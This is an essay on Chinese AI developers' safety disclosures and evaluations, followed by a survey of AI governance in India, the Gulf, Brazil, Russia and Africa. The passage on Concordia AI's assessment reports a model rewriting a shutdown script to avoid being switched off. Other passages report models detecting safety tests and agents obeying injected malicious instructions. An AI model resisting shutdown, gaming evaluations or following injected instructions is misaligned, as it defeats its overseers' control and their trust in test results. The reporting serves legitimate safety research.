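A technical paper or a model card (the document that describes a model on its release) shows what a company is willing to say publicly, and other researchers can sometimes repeat the experiments. But the company decides what to release, so researchers can't easily tell what an omission means.

Chinese AI companies rarely publish safety information about their models. SemiAnalysis, a Californian research firm, reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese developers released between 2021 and September 15, 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). It found no safety disclosure for 813 of them, and found a safety result that it could match to the specific model for 31. Only nine of those 31 models had such a result at or before launch, when it could still affect a customer's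 decision to use the model.

The 3.6% in the headline probably makes the companies look worse than they are. The nine developers released about 95 models each, and many of these were presumably small variants that few companies anywhere would test separately. Counting companies instead of releases gives a higher rate. Labenz reported on Cognitive Revolution that five of ten publish safety evaluations, and Concordia AI's own count was three of 13. Companies may also run tests they don't publish, such as those for a CAC filing.

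Published policies on severe risk are rarer than test results. On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek released a summary of its policy, which covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (Liu, 2026) explains that DeepSeek will turn off the filters that protect its own web service when it tests each model it plans to publish, because people who download the weights don't get those filters. DeepSeek then places the model in one of three tiers for each risk.

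| Tier | Capability in the risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the normal safety assessment |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier models that companies keep behind controlled access | Further analysis against "red lines", strict precautions and approval by an ethics committee |
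| L3 | Level with or above those frontier models | Evidence of an adequate margin between the remaining risk and the red lines, and the committee's approval |

A red line is a level of risk the company treats as intolerable. The committee has at least seven members from management, safety, legal and other teams, and may invite outside experts. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) adds that approval for the web service doesn't cover publishing the weights.

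The tiers compare a model with its rivals, so a model's tier can change even if the danger it poses does not. If another company publishes a more capable model, DeepSeek's next one may be rated L1 instead of L2 and avoid the committee's review. DeepSeek could reply that a model weaker than one already available adds little risk, which is true as long as the earlier release was safe. The document is also only a statement of intent. As Liu notes, nobody yet knows whether companies will keep such promises when they conflict with commercial interests.

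### Testing the models

Anyone can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's permission, and the developer can't filter the answers or change the model during the test. This makes Chinese models easier to study than most American ones. Researchers can learn what a model can do and what it refuses to do, but little about the company's own tests or intentions.

The most detailed recent example is Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), which came out a week before DeepSeek's policy. Concordia AI tested the model for cyber offence, biological risks, chemical risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, both with and without guardrails (extra filters a provider adds around a model). It compared the results with those of the April version of V4 Pro, two other Chinese models and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol.

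DeepSeek's model was less dangerous than the best open-weight and closed models in all five areas, which would probably place it in tier L1 for each. It could help a user find and exploit software flaws but couldn't carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself. Its safeguards had improved since April but were weak against determined attackers. When testers tried to bypass them, its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100. Guardrails made the model 18 to 47 points more robust.

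In tests without guardrails, the model rewrote a shutdown script to avoid being switched off in 40% of the relevant cases, and in 12% when guardrails were in place. Concordia AI advises caution about these results because the model often appeared to recognise that it was being tested. The true rate could be higher, because a model that suspects a test may behave better than usual, or lower, because it may treat the scenario as a game in which disobedience harms nobody.

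Such suspicion is fairly new in Chinese models. In June, Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that it had risen from almost nothing to near American levels within a few months. Neo Research, the lab behind the finding, observed it in Kimi K2.6 and an earlier V4 Pro, according to *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026). Results from 2025 and 2026 may therefore not be comparable, even on the same test.

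DeepSeek paid a fee agreed in advance for the assessment and had no right to review or veto the findings. Concordia AI still has reasons to stay on good terms with DeepSeek, because it sells advice to companies and DeepSeek's new policy refers to red lines from a framework that Concordia AI wrote with the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The shutdown result suggests that Concordia AI wasn't lenient. Its position inside China probably has more influence on its choice of subjects. None of the five areas covers political censorship, which foreign critics of Chinese models often test first.

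### The risk monitor

Concordia AI also runs the Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, which compares Chinese and foreign models on the same tests. It gives each model one score for dangerous capability and another for safety, and plots one against the other. The most worrying models score high on dangerous capability and low on safety.

The platform began in late 2025, covering 15 developers and four risk areas. *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, Concordia AI's summary of the first results, reports that over the previous year the highest risk index had risen by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. The indices for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low in every area. In cyber offence, biology and chemistry, the indices for DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and MiniMax rose early in the year and then fell.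 The loss-of-control index rose sharply for Grok, from the American company xAI, and the biology index rose for Tencent's Hunyuan.

Open-weight and closed models were about equally safe overall, but open-weight models scored notably lower in biology. On a test of resistance to 31 ways of bypassing safeguards, only 40% of all models scored above 80, and only the GPT and Claude families did so consistently.

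By mid-2026, the monitor covered 47 models and had added manipulation as a fifth area. In May, Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. It launched version 2.0 of the monitor at the World AI Conference in Shanghai on July 19 and announced in August that risk indices had risen severalfold, with several models crossing a key threshold. More capable models are one likely cause, but the new version may also have changed the tests or scoring, which could account for some of the rise. Comparing the new figures with those from 2025 would require scoring the same models under both versions.

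### Tests by CAICT

Chinese state bodies know more than they publish. In July 2025, CAICT released safety and security tests of 15 models, nine from Alibaba, four from Zhipu and two from DeepSeek. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes the tests as covering models that write code. CAICT rated the risk as "controllable" for one model, low for three, medium for nine and high for two.

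Most of the detailed results are anonymous, so a customer can't use them to avoid the riskiest models. But at least five of the 11 models that CAICT rated medium or high must have been Alibaba's, because Zhipu and DeepSeek had only six models between them. Alibaba supplied most of the models, so this doesn't show that it is careless.

CAICT also reported that an unnamed Chinese reasoning model, one that works through a problem before answering, produced harmful content three times as often when users tried to induce it. Without the starting rate, readers can't tell whether the rate rose from 1% to 3% or from 20% to 60%. In one result where the model is named, a joint test by CAICT and the company Ant Group found that 6% of the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1 touched on sensitive categories.

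CAICT probably keeps results anonymous partly to get companies to cooperate. It recruits them through an industry alliance, and for its 2026 round it invited them to register their models, with tests in June and July and certificates afterwards. A company that expected a humiliating public result could decline to take part. Because participation is voluntary, weak developers can also avoid the tests, so the averages may make the industry look better than it is.

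The Shanghai AI Laboratory has a different conflict of interest, because it both builds its own models and evaluates other developers' models. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Paul Triolo thinks that building models gives the laboratory expertise an outside tester would lack. But he found little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to a company's model before release, or that its findings affect official approval.

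### Washington's view of the models

*Red Lines* (Remler, 2026), a June report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, assesses seven Chinese developers as a danger to the United States. It considers military and cyber uses, censorship and espionage, and economic dependence. Remler argues that Americans should ask what Chinese models can already do rather than how many months they trail, because a model that can run a cyber campaign is dangerous even if an American one is better. He concludes that Chinese models can already contribute meaningfully to cyberattacks. His argument is a useful corrective to DeepSeek's tiers, which depend entirely on comparisons with other models.

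Remler's most striking figure is that DeepSeek-based agents are 12 times more likely than American ones to follow malicious instructions. The ratio matches one from a September 2025 evaluation by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's testing body. CAISI measured how often agents obeyed hostile instructions that an outsider had inserted into their work. In another test, under a common type of attack, DeepSeek's model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. But the DeepSeek model dated from May 2025, and the company had released V4 Pro by the time Remler published.

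Remler advised the State Department on AI before he joined CNAS, and he writes for American officials, so he has a good view of how Washington uses evidence. He complains that by June 2026 the Commerce Department had published only three assessments of Chinese models, each weeks or months late, and he wants one within 72 hours of every release. The British and American assessment of Kimi K3 in July came closer to what he asked for.

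His perspective also leads him to see Chinese rules almost entirely as a means of political control. When he describes TC260's 2025 framework, he highlights "challenges to existing social order" and supply chains but omits the framework's principle on loss of control. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, supported the report. CNAS says its funders have no control over its conclusions, and the argument shows no sign of such control.

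Government testers have their own incentives. CAISI belongs to the department that administers American export controls on chips, so its superiors benefit from evidence that Chinese models are dangerous and inferior. Its results are still among the best available, because CAISI names the models and describes the tests, and outsiders can try to repeat them on the published weights. The joint test of Kimi K3 had a further check, because British testers had to agree with the result.

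### Filings, job advertisements and official lists

Company filings are useful because a company can get into legal trouble for lying in them. Zhipu and MiniMax listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026, and their prospectuses had to describe shareholders, spending and business risks. Researchers can learn from prospectuses how much a company spends on computing power and which regulations concern its lawyers, but seldom how many people work on severe risks. They can also use registration records, which list shareholders, to check claims about ownership, such as the claim by Alvin Wang Graylin, another contributor to the conference report, that DeepSeek is now partly state-owned.

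Job advertisements can show a change of priorities before a company announces it. According to Concordia AI, ByteDance set up a new safety department in autumn 2026. The department's advertisements would help show whether it wants people who can test agents for deception or people who can remove forbidden posts. Researchers have to read the list of duties, because *anquan* in a job title can refer to either kind of work. Even then, a company may never fill the post, or may hire someone and ignore them.

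The CAC's list of filed chatbots shows who may offer a service to the public and roughly when they got permission. Over time, it can also show whether approvals are speeding up and which provinces' companies get them. It omits test scores, reasons for delay, and companies that withdrew or never passed. The filing rules don't cover every public service, so a model's absence from the list doesn't mean its developer broke the law, although Remler calls the list a registry of "all public-facing AI products".

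### Interviews and visits

Researchers can learn things from conversations that no document contains. On his trip to China, Labenz learned that companies deal with the CAC weekly and sometimes daily. Such frequent contact suggests that regulators influence products long before a formal filing, which a researcher would miss by reading only the published rules. He also asked a professor who had published widely on AI safety whether colleagues spent lunch comparing their estimates of the probability of catastrophe, as some Americans do. The professor said they didn't, and wondered whether Americans really did.

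Labenz did not name the people he met, so readers cannot check how senior they were or how many of them said the same thing. He paid for his own trip and accepted only about half a dozen meals from his hosts.

Graylin and Triolo both attended the 2026 World AI Conference but came away with different impressions. Graylin reported that Chinese labs generally treat safety as a matter of compliance, and that loss of control is largely absent from their priorities. Triolo thought that attitudes had changed a great deal in a year and that China's growing safety community now deserved to be taken seriously. Both may be right, but each account is incomplete on its own, because Graylin was describing companies and Triolo mostly institutes and university groups.

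Interviewees also have their own interests. Several told Graylin that if Washington cared about safety it would let China buy more computing power, since labs short of chips are more likely to cut corners on testing. The argument may have some merit, but the people making it wanted the chips. Lab leaders also told him that the government wasn't pressing them to close their models, in the same month that Reuters and the Financial Times reported official talks about restricting exports of the best ones. Graylin offers three explanations: the labs didn't know, officials disagreed among themselves, or the planned restriction was narrower than it sounded. Researchers could distinguish between these using an official text, such as the new export controls that Concordia AI analysed in October, but not through more interviews with the same lab leaders.

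### Track-two dialogues

A track-two dialogue brings together experts from different countries for unofficial talks, sometimes with officials present in a private capacity. The same people often meet for years, so they can repeat a question to see whether the answer has changed, and learn what the other side means by a term. The glossaries by Brookings and Tsinghua, with their two definitions of "loss of control", came out of such a dialogue.

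Some dialogues publish joint statements. At a meeting in Beijing in March 2024, Western and Chinese scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, agreed that AI should not help build weapons of mass destruction, or copy or improve itself without human approval. The statement is good evidence of what prominent Chinese scientists would sign with foreigners, but it doesn't bind their government or the companies that build the models.

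Much of the discussion takes place around larger events. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) describes the Shanghai conference as a hub for workshops and policy dialogues. Chinese experts also travel for these discussions. *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* (Maxwell, 2026), which draws on Politico's reporting, reports that a Concordia AI delegation briefed staff at OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters in October 2026 and met technology companies in New York and Washington. Google DeepMind has taken part in discussions hosted by Concordia AI. Kwan Yee Ng, who runs Concordia AI's international work, said that American researchers particularly wanted to know whether China would slow down if the United States did, and how seriously Chinese companies took the risks.

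Those are the right questions, but a group that exists to connect the two sides isn't an impartial source of answers, because it has a reason to emphasise what they share. It also can't speak for the Politburo. Track-two meetings have a similar bias, since organisers invite people who are willing to cooperate and to speak to foreigners. Chinese participants may be giving their own opinion or a ministry-approved line, and the rules of the meeting usually stop a researcher from quoting them either way. Researchers do best to treat what they hear as a lead to check against later documents. For example, Graylin heard several people, unprompted, support an international standard for safety tests, modelled on the work of the UN's nuclear agency. If officials share that interest, it should turn up in China's proposals to the UN or in TC260's work plans.

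### Do Chinese developers lag on safety?

Labenz starts from the accepted view that Chinese models have weaker safeguards than the leading American ones, and argues that OpenAI and Anthropic account for much of the difference. On air, he said "a lot" of the reported gap would disappear without those two companies, but the wording in the episode's notes is "most".

He relies on Concordia AI's monitor and on Adam Gleave of FAR.AI, a safety research group that studies how easily people can get round safeguards. The monitor's first results partly support his argument, since Grok, an American model, became riskier while several Chinese model families improved. Gleave's ranking supports it less. Gleave ranks OpenAI's and Anthropic's models as the hardest to break, Grok and Google's Gemini as easier, and Chinese models as easier still, so a gap remains even when the two leaders are excluded.

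The comparison is also lopsided, because Labenz removes the two best American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, and keeps the best Chinese ones. It still helps show whether American companies in general are more careful than Chinese ones, since two companies don't represent a whole country. But it is less useful to someone worried about the most capable systems, because OpenAI and Anthropic are the American companies that matter most there. Anthropic sponsors the podcast, which gives Labenz a reason to speak well of Anthropic but little reason to defend Chinese companies.

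The gap between Chinese and American developers is wider in their published safety commitments. At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, companies promised to publish frameworks by the Paris summit of February 2025, setting out what level of severe risk they would find intolerable and how they would stay below it. Zhipu signed in Seoul, and MiniMax and 01.AI signed later. As of July 2026, according to Labenz, the Chinese signatories had never published their frameworks. In the same month, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller ones, so the American lead on this measure extends beyond Anthropic and OpenAI.

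A company can publish a framework and still act unsafely. The Future of Life Institute found that the Western documents sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides, and it urged Anthropic to reverse its retreat from an earlier commitment to pause. Labenz suspects that Chinese companies and officials both regard standards as the government's job, so a company that published its own might seem to overstep. This was plausible in July, but it is less so now that DeepSeek, which never signed the Seoul commitments, has published a policy close to what the signatories promised.

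Chinese developers are therefore well behind OpenAI and Anthropic on safeguards, and probably somewhat behind Google and xAI. They are even further behind on disclosure. How their private precautions compare is unknown, because no outside body has inspected them. Open weights make the practical gap larger than the gap in scores, since even a good filter on DeepSeek's website does not protect copies of the model running on other computers.

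The gap may be narrowing. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages, and Moonshot has taken steps to curb Kimi's use in cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, thinks Chinese companies are finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. These changes are only months old, and outsiders have not yet tested whether most of them work.

### What keeps researchers out

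Some evidence is hard for foreign researchers to get. In 2023, the journal database CNKI cut many overseas subscribers off from parts of its collection, including dissertations, conference papers and statistical yearbooks. Suppliers of Chinese company records restricted foreign users at about the same time. These restrictions most affect research on Chinese law and local statistics. It isn't clear how much of this access has returned.

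Some official websites are harder to access than others. Labenz's staff still could not reach the CAC's dedicated filing site in summer 2026, but the agency also publishes lists of approved services on its main site, as it did in January. Researchers learn to save a copy of such pages at once, since an agency can move or delete them without notice.

Sanctions affect fewer people but more severely. In March 2021, Beijing retaliated for European sanctions over Xinjiang by sanctioning several European politicians, scholars and institutions, including the Mercator Institute for China Studies (MERICS) in Berlin. The measures restrict travel to China and dealings with Chinese partners. Beijing lifted its sanctions on members of the European Parliament in April 2025, but there is no clear sign that it has done the same for MERICS. The institute still publishes, but much of what it studies is public,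 including Xi's speech, which its analyst Rebecca Arcesati commented on in July 2026. The sanctions hinder interviews and joint projects more, and they may make scholars elsewhere more hesitant to criticise Beijing.

Interviewees run the greatest legal risk, since they stay in China while a foreign researcher can usually leave. China's revised Counter-Espionage Law, which took effect in July 2023, extended the definition of espionage beyond state secrets to other documents and data that bear on national security. The law doesn't precisely define which documents and data these are, so an engineer can't be certain that a remark about chip supplies or a ministry's plans is safe. A few weeks before the revised law took effect, police visited offices of Capvision, a consultancy that arranges paid interviews with experts.

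Chinese experts also face obstacles to visiting the United States. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid the country. Some experts could still go in late 2026, when Concordia AI toured the United States, though its staff may have had an easier time than a chief engineer at DeepSeek would. Americans have their own reason to limit contact with Chinese officials, since frequent contact can complicate a later security clearance. A nervous source may be safest talking at a public conference in Singapore or Geneva, and even there a careful researcher asks about published documents first.

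## India, the Gulf states, Brazil, Russia and others

Specialists in other emerging powers are even rarer than specialists in China. 80,000 Hours has spent most of its research time on China and calls experience with the others "currently under-explored". Its focus on technological leadership helps it identify the next company like DeepSeek, but leads it to undervalue countries that affect AI in other ways, such as by hosting data centres, choosing whose models to buy or voting in international bodies.

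Its ranking of these countries also varies. 80,000 Hours' *Specialist in emerging global powers*, a much shorter review based on what it calls a "shallow investigation", picks India and Russia as the countries to watch and, unlike the longer guide, doesn't mention the Gulf. Neither piece examines how any of these governments makes AI policy, so both rankings are best treated as first guesses.

### India

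India has nearly 1.5 billion people, a large supply of engineers and a government that other powers want on their side, but no AI developer near the frontier. The state is trying to build up domestic companies. *Global Artificial Intelligence Governance Trends* (Yao, 2026), a report by a team at Fudan University in Shanghai, describes an IndiaAI Mission with seven pillars. The mission supports Sarvam AI, which builds Indian models, and a language programme, Bhashini, is assembling data in more than 22 Indian languages. The mission has also gathered about 38,000 AI chips for companies and universities to share at subsidised rates. By comparison, the American company xAI had about 200,000 at a single site in 2025.

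India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology makes most national AI policy. In its AI governance guidelines of November 2025, it decided against a separate AI law for now and relied on existing laws. It proposed a group to coordinate ministries, an expert committee to advise it, and a national AI Safety Institute for testing and research. The guidelines aren't binding, but in February 2026 the ministry amended its binding rules for online platforms to require labels on AI-generated media. The Reserve Bank of India supervises lenders that use AI. State governments control land, water and the police, so they have a large say in where data centres are built and whether police use facial recognition.

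In the same month, New Delhi hosted the fourth summit in the series that Britain began at Bletchley Park in 2023. Yao's team observed that, like the Paris summit, it moved away from safety towards development, innovation and investment. Balanced Economy's *India's AI Summit*, a campaign group's critique, objected that the United States and China still hadn't accepted binding obligations on their companies. It was less critical of India's aim of depending less on either country's technology companies, and noted that the hosts showed Indian models running on Indian cloud infrastructure. The summit would probably disappoint anyone who judged it as a safety meeting, but Indian officials who wanted to present the country as a third supplier had reason to be pleased.

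80,000 Hours thinks India's many English speakers reduce the need for outside specialists. Much Indian material is available in English. Ministries publish in it, Supreme Court judges write in it, and the English text of a national law is authoritative. Many Indian researchers also write in English. Suri (2025), for example, assessed the country's AI talent, data and research in *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle* for Carnegie India, a think tank in New Delhi. Foreigners can read all this the day it appears, but few can do the same with a Chinese draft regulation.

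However, only about one in ten Indians told the 2011 census that they spoke English. Most senior officials, judges and executives speak it, but most voters don't, and neither do most of the people who will encounter AI in a welfare office or a village school. State politicians campaign in languages such as Telugu, Tamil and Marathi. Google plans a $15 billion AI hub at Visakhapatnam, in Andhra Pradesh, and the Telugu press would probably report local complaints about land or water there well before an English newspaper in Delhi did.

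Researchers who write in English can also mean different things by the same term. *ASTRA* (Aggarwal, Basotia and colleagues, 2026) is about "AI safety", but many of the risks it describes would surprise a researcher in London or San Francisco. Most of the team work at Ashoka University, near Delhi, and their database of risks starts with education and lending. They define a safety risk as a hazard that comes from a flaw in a system's design, and their rule of thumb is that a risk counts if a new version of the AI could remove it. A model that makes malicious deepfakes on request therefore counts, because better safeguards could stop it. An autonomous weapon that kills its intended target doesn't count, because it works as designed, and neither does the disruption of the labour market.

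Aggarwal and colleagues use caste as their main example of a risk that foreign lists of AI risks omit. Many Indians use initials to conceal their caste, so a bias test that sorted people by surname would miss them. The researchers also count lost benefits as a risk. In their view, an AI tool that helps large farms but not smallholders with poor internet connections has failed, even if it has harmed nobody. They also warn against running identity or payment systems on foreign companies' models. A researcher who assumed that "AI safety" in Delhi meant preventing loss of control would misunderstand much of this work, even though it is written in clear English.

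80,000 Hours is right that work on India needs fewer translators than work on China, but that doesn't show it needs fewer specialists. An English speaker still has to learn how the ministry works and what a frontier model can do. Few people know both, and the obvious way to find more is to recruit Indians, since 80,000 Hours thinks natives of a country are especially well suited to this work.

### Saudi Arabia and the Emirates

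Saudi Arabia and the Emirates are using their money and energy to build very large data centres. In May 2025, the Emirates and the United States announced a data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi that could eventually draw five gigawatts, about the output of five large nuclear reactors. OpenAI plans to use part of it. In November 2025, the United States authorised G42, an Emirati AI company, and Humain, a Saudi one, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company, has put money into OpenAI and xAI.

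80,000 Hours considers the Gulf's exact role unclear. It is fairly clear that both countries will host and finance AI on a large scale, but much less clear how much control this will give them. American companies may run the servers, and the US government can refuse to license further chip shipments, but the host country controls the land, power supply and police. An international agreement that relied on inspecting large data centres would need Abu Dhabi's consent.

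Access to chips also depends on events that have little to do with AI. In July 2026, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported, alongside its article *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*, that Washington had relaxed its chip curbs for the Emirates after Emirati support in the Iran conflict. A forecaster who followed only chips and models would have had little reason to expect this change.

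A few people make the main AI decisions in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, the Emirati president's brother and national security adviser, chairs both G42 and the Abu Dhabi council that sets AI policy. In Saudi Arabia, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs Humain and the sovereign wealth fund that owns it, while the Saudi Data and AI Authority, a government body, drafts national policy. When the same people regulate, fund and run AI companies, they can settle questions without a public debate that researchers could follow.

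Much Gulf business is done in English, so foreigners can read company announcements, strategies and many contracts in English. The authoritative text of laws is in Arabic. Arabic takes an English speaker about as long to learn as Chinese, but it gives access to less policy material, because Gulf governments publish far fewer drafts and comments than Beijing does. One exception came in April 2025, when the Saudi communications regulator asked for comments on a draft law that would let foreign governments keep data in the kingdom under their own laws. For most other questions, a specialist needs contacts close to the ruling families.

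Such contacts are hard to make and can be dangerous to pursue. In 2018 the Emirates arrested Matthew Hedges, a British doctoral student researching the country's security policy, and a court sentenced him to life in prison for spying before the president pardoned him. English-language research on Gulf AI tends to focus on the US government's concerns, above all whether American chips will end up in China. It covers much less about what the Gulf's rulers would do with the chips in a crisis.

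### Brazil

Brazil has more than 200 million people, gets most of its electricity from renewable sources, and has long experience of leading coalitions of developing countries. Yao's team report that the country plans to invest 23 billion reais (about $4 billion) in AI over four years, and that President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva has repeatedly criticised the power of large technology companies. Brazil's main AI bill passed the Senate in December 2024 and went to the Chamber of Deputies. Okolo and Raji (2026) explain in *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* that the bill sorts systems into excessive-risk and high-risk categories, requires an assessment before a system goes on the market, and sets penalties. They listed it as pending in mid-2025, and there is no clear sign that it has since become law.

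Much of what AI governance research cites on Brazil's AI bill comes from lawyers' summaries in English. These describe what companies may have to do, but seldom who is fighting over the text. A researcher who reads Portuguese could have followed how senators removed social media algorithms from the high-risk list before the vote, and how artists campaigned for payment when companies train models on their work.

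Other Brazilian institutions have regulated AI without waiting for Congress. The electoral court banned deepfakes from campaigns in February 2024. That July, the data protection authority ordered Meta to stop training AI on Brazilians' personal data, and kept the order in force for about two months. Someone who followed only the bill would conclude that Brazil had no binding rules on AI.

80,000 Hours is unsure whether learning Portuguese, Hindi, Arabic or Russian is worthwhile, and says the answer depends on how hard the language is and how much decision-makers use English. Portuguese looks like the best choice of the four on those criteria. 80,000 Hours estimates that a Western European language takes about six months of full-time study, compared with about 18 for Chinese, and Brazilian politicians conduct nearly all their business in Portuguese.

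### Russia

Russian companies such as Sberbank and Yandex build AI models, but none competes with the leading Chinese developers, so 80,000 Hours is right to rank Russia low among likely builders of frontier AI. Its reasoning is less convincing about who will misuse AI or obstruct rules for it. Russia has nuclear weapons, a veto in the UN Security Council, skilled state hackers and several years of experience using drones against Ukraine. Open-weight models also partly make up for Russia's weak AI industry. For example, the Russian bank T-Bank built its T-Pro models on Alibaba's Qwen.

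Russia's diplomacy on military AI is also hard to predict from its relations with the United States and China. In December 2023, Russia and India were two of the four countries that voted against a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons. Brazil and the United States voted for it, while China, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates abstained.

The Kremlin sets the direction of AI policy through a national strategy that President Vladimir Putin approved in 2019 and revised in 2024. Sberbank, a state-controlled bank, helped draft the strategy and is one of the main companies carrying it out. Ministries issue decrees and plans in Russian, and the English versions are often brief. English-language research concentrates on the armed forces. Samuel Bendett of CNA, an American defence research organisation, is one of the few analysts who have followed Russian military AI for years.

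Foreign researchers have lost most of their other sources. The Russian government closed the Carnegie Endowment's Moscow centre in April 2022, and 80,000 Hours reports that the British and American governments advised against all travel to Russia as of January 2026. Researchers who can't interview officials depend on documents, Russian media and people who have left the country. Being able to read Russian is therefore more important than it was before the invasion of Ukraine.

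### Indonesia, Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa

Indonesia makes policy in Indonesian. It belongs to ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, whose voluntary 2024 guide sorts AI systems by how much human oversight they need. The parliaments of Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa work largely in English, so the need for translation can't explain why foreigners pay so little attention to these countries. Four consolidated AI bills passed a second reading in Nigeria's House of Representatives in December 2024. Okolo and Raji fault one of the bills for requiring risk assessments without defining levels of risk. A Kenyan bill would set up a robotics and AI society and require licences, which critics think could hold back innovation. South Africa's Global Center on AI Governance, founded in 2024, does research across the continent. Under South Africa's 2025 presidency, the G20 group of large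 economies planned five AI innovation centres in Africa.

### Whether countries without leading developers merit more research

In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?*, Abungu, Malonza and Adan (2023) of the ILINA Program, which has its roots in Kenya, argued that their field was wrong to treat most of the world as bystanders. They pointed to a recruitment round at Open Philanthropy, then by far the largest funder of this work. For its AI policy posts, it preferred candidates who specialised in the United States, the European Union, Britain or China. The researchers dealt only with global catastrophe. They asked whether countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil could affect the creation of AI that outperforms the best humans, makes its own plans and pursues goals its makers didn't intend.

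Abungu and colleagues give three technical reasons for thinking they could. One is that such AI might be trained on their territory. Running an application requires constant exchanges with its users, so the servers should be near them. Training doesn't, so a developer could do it wherever land and power are cheap. Governments that want investment can offer tax breaks and land. The paper also cites India's own supercomputers, the best of which, AIRAWAT, ranked 75th in the world in 2023.

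Some of this evidence was weak even then. Abungu and colleagues assumed that a data centre needed at least ten megawatts to train the most capable models, and suggested that Amazon's site in South Africa qualified because a ten-megawatt solar farm served it. But solar farms produce their full output only in strong sunshine, perhaps a quarter of the time on average, and the size of a power contract isn't a reliable measure of the size of a data centre. AIRAWAT was never close to what frontier developers used. The general argument has still held up well. The planned Abu Dhabi campus is 500 times the ten-megawatt threshold, although the Emirates weren't among the paper's leading examples.

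Open models are another technical reason, because if companies keep publishing powerful weights, developers anywhere can train the models further and perhaps make them dangerous. This matters more than it did in 2023, since the best open-weight models now trail the closed ones by only a few months. Yao's team describe a Malaysian company that runs DeepSeek's models on Chinese chips, and a national platform that has adapted models from Zhipu (Z.ai). These are ordinary commercial uses, but they show how easily a country without a leading developer can run and modify an advanced model.

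The third is human feedback. Developers improve models by having people rate the models' answers, and many of those people live in poorer countries, whose governments could regulate the work. This is probably the weakest of the three now, because developers increasingly use automatic checks and other AI models to grade answers, and can move rating work to another country quite easily.

The strategic reason concerns treaties. Poorer countries have often changed international rules by uniting around an argument about what the rules were for. Abungu and colleagues cite climate talks, where many of these countries argued that cutting emissions would hold back their growth, and patents, where they argued that public health should come before intellectual property. In 2001 the members of the World Trade Organization confirmed that governments could license copies of patented medicines. Abungu and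 colleagues also ask what would happen if the same countries decided that highly capable AI was essential to their development. These countries might then resist any treaty that slowed it down. Under India's guidelines, innovation already takes priority over restraint, all else being equal.

Okolo and Raji's main argument is that it is unfair for Western governments and a few companies to write rules for Global Majority countries without including them. Five Latin American states, for example, helped draft the Council of Europe's convention, the first binding treaty on AI, but no Global Majority country had signed it by July 2025. Okolo and Raji want rotating leadership in international bodies, money for travel and local research, and regional centres in cities such as Nairobi, São Paulo and Jakarta.

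They build on two earlier pieces. One is a 2023 GovAI article in which Sumaya Nur Adan argued for including the global south in discussions of AI governance. The other, a 2024 paper on voice and access from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, dealt with both the development of AI and its governance. Adan also co-wrote the "bystanders" paper, and Okolo and Abungu were among the Oxford paper's 12 authors. Because the same few people wrote much of the case for more research, the four papers are not independent judgements. The overlap is also a sign of how small this specialism is.

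The main argument against studying these countries is that it takes scarce people away from the places where the decisions are made. American and Chinese companies build nearly all the models near the frontier, and it is their governments that could restrain them. A Kenyan law would not have changed how OpenAI or Moonshot trained its latest model. If 80,000 Hours is roughly right that fewer than 100 people work on coordination between China and the West, moving five of them to work on Brazil or Kenya would be a serious loss.

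The trade-off is less severe than that suggests, because researchers aren't interchangeable. A lawyer in Lagos who studies Nigeria's AI bills is unlikely to become a good analyst of the CAC. When money is limited, a funder does have to choose, but if a neglected country matters at all, we should learn more from the first competent study of it than from another paper on a well-covered country.

Some of these countries matter to the plans of the United States and China. If Washington and Beijing agreed to limit the largest training runs, companies would have a strong incentive to move those runs to a third country with chips and electricity, and the agreement would fail unless that country cooperated. The Emirates are an obvious candidate, and India could become one. This argument doesn't apply to Fiji, whose national digital strategy Okolo and Raji also discuss. Concern about catastrophe therefore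 justifies research on a handful of countries that host computing power, adapt strong models or lead voting blocs. The case for wider coverage is fairness, since people in Fiji will live with AI whether or not their government can influence it.

Good coverage needs country knowledge. In the Asian part of their survey, Okolo and Raji list a Chinese AI law drafted by scholars among the region's draft legislation, although it isn't a government bill. They also list the Digital India Act, which ministers had presented in 2023 without publishing a full draft. These are small errors in a survey of five regions, but specialists in the two countries would have caught them.

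### Who joined WAICO

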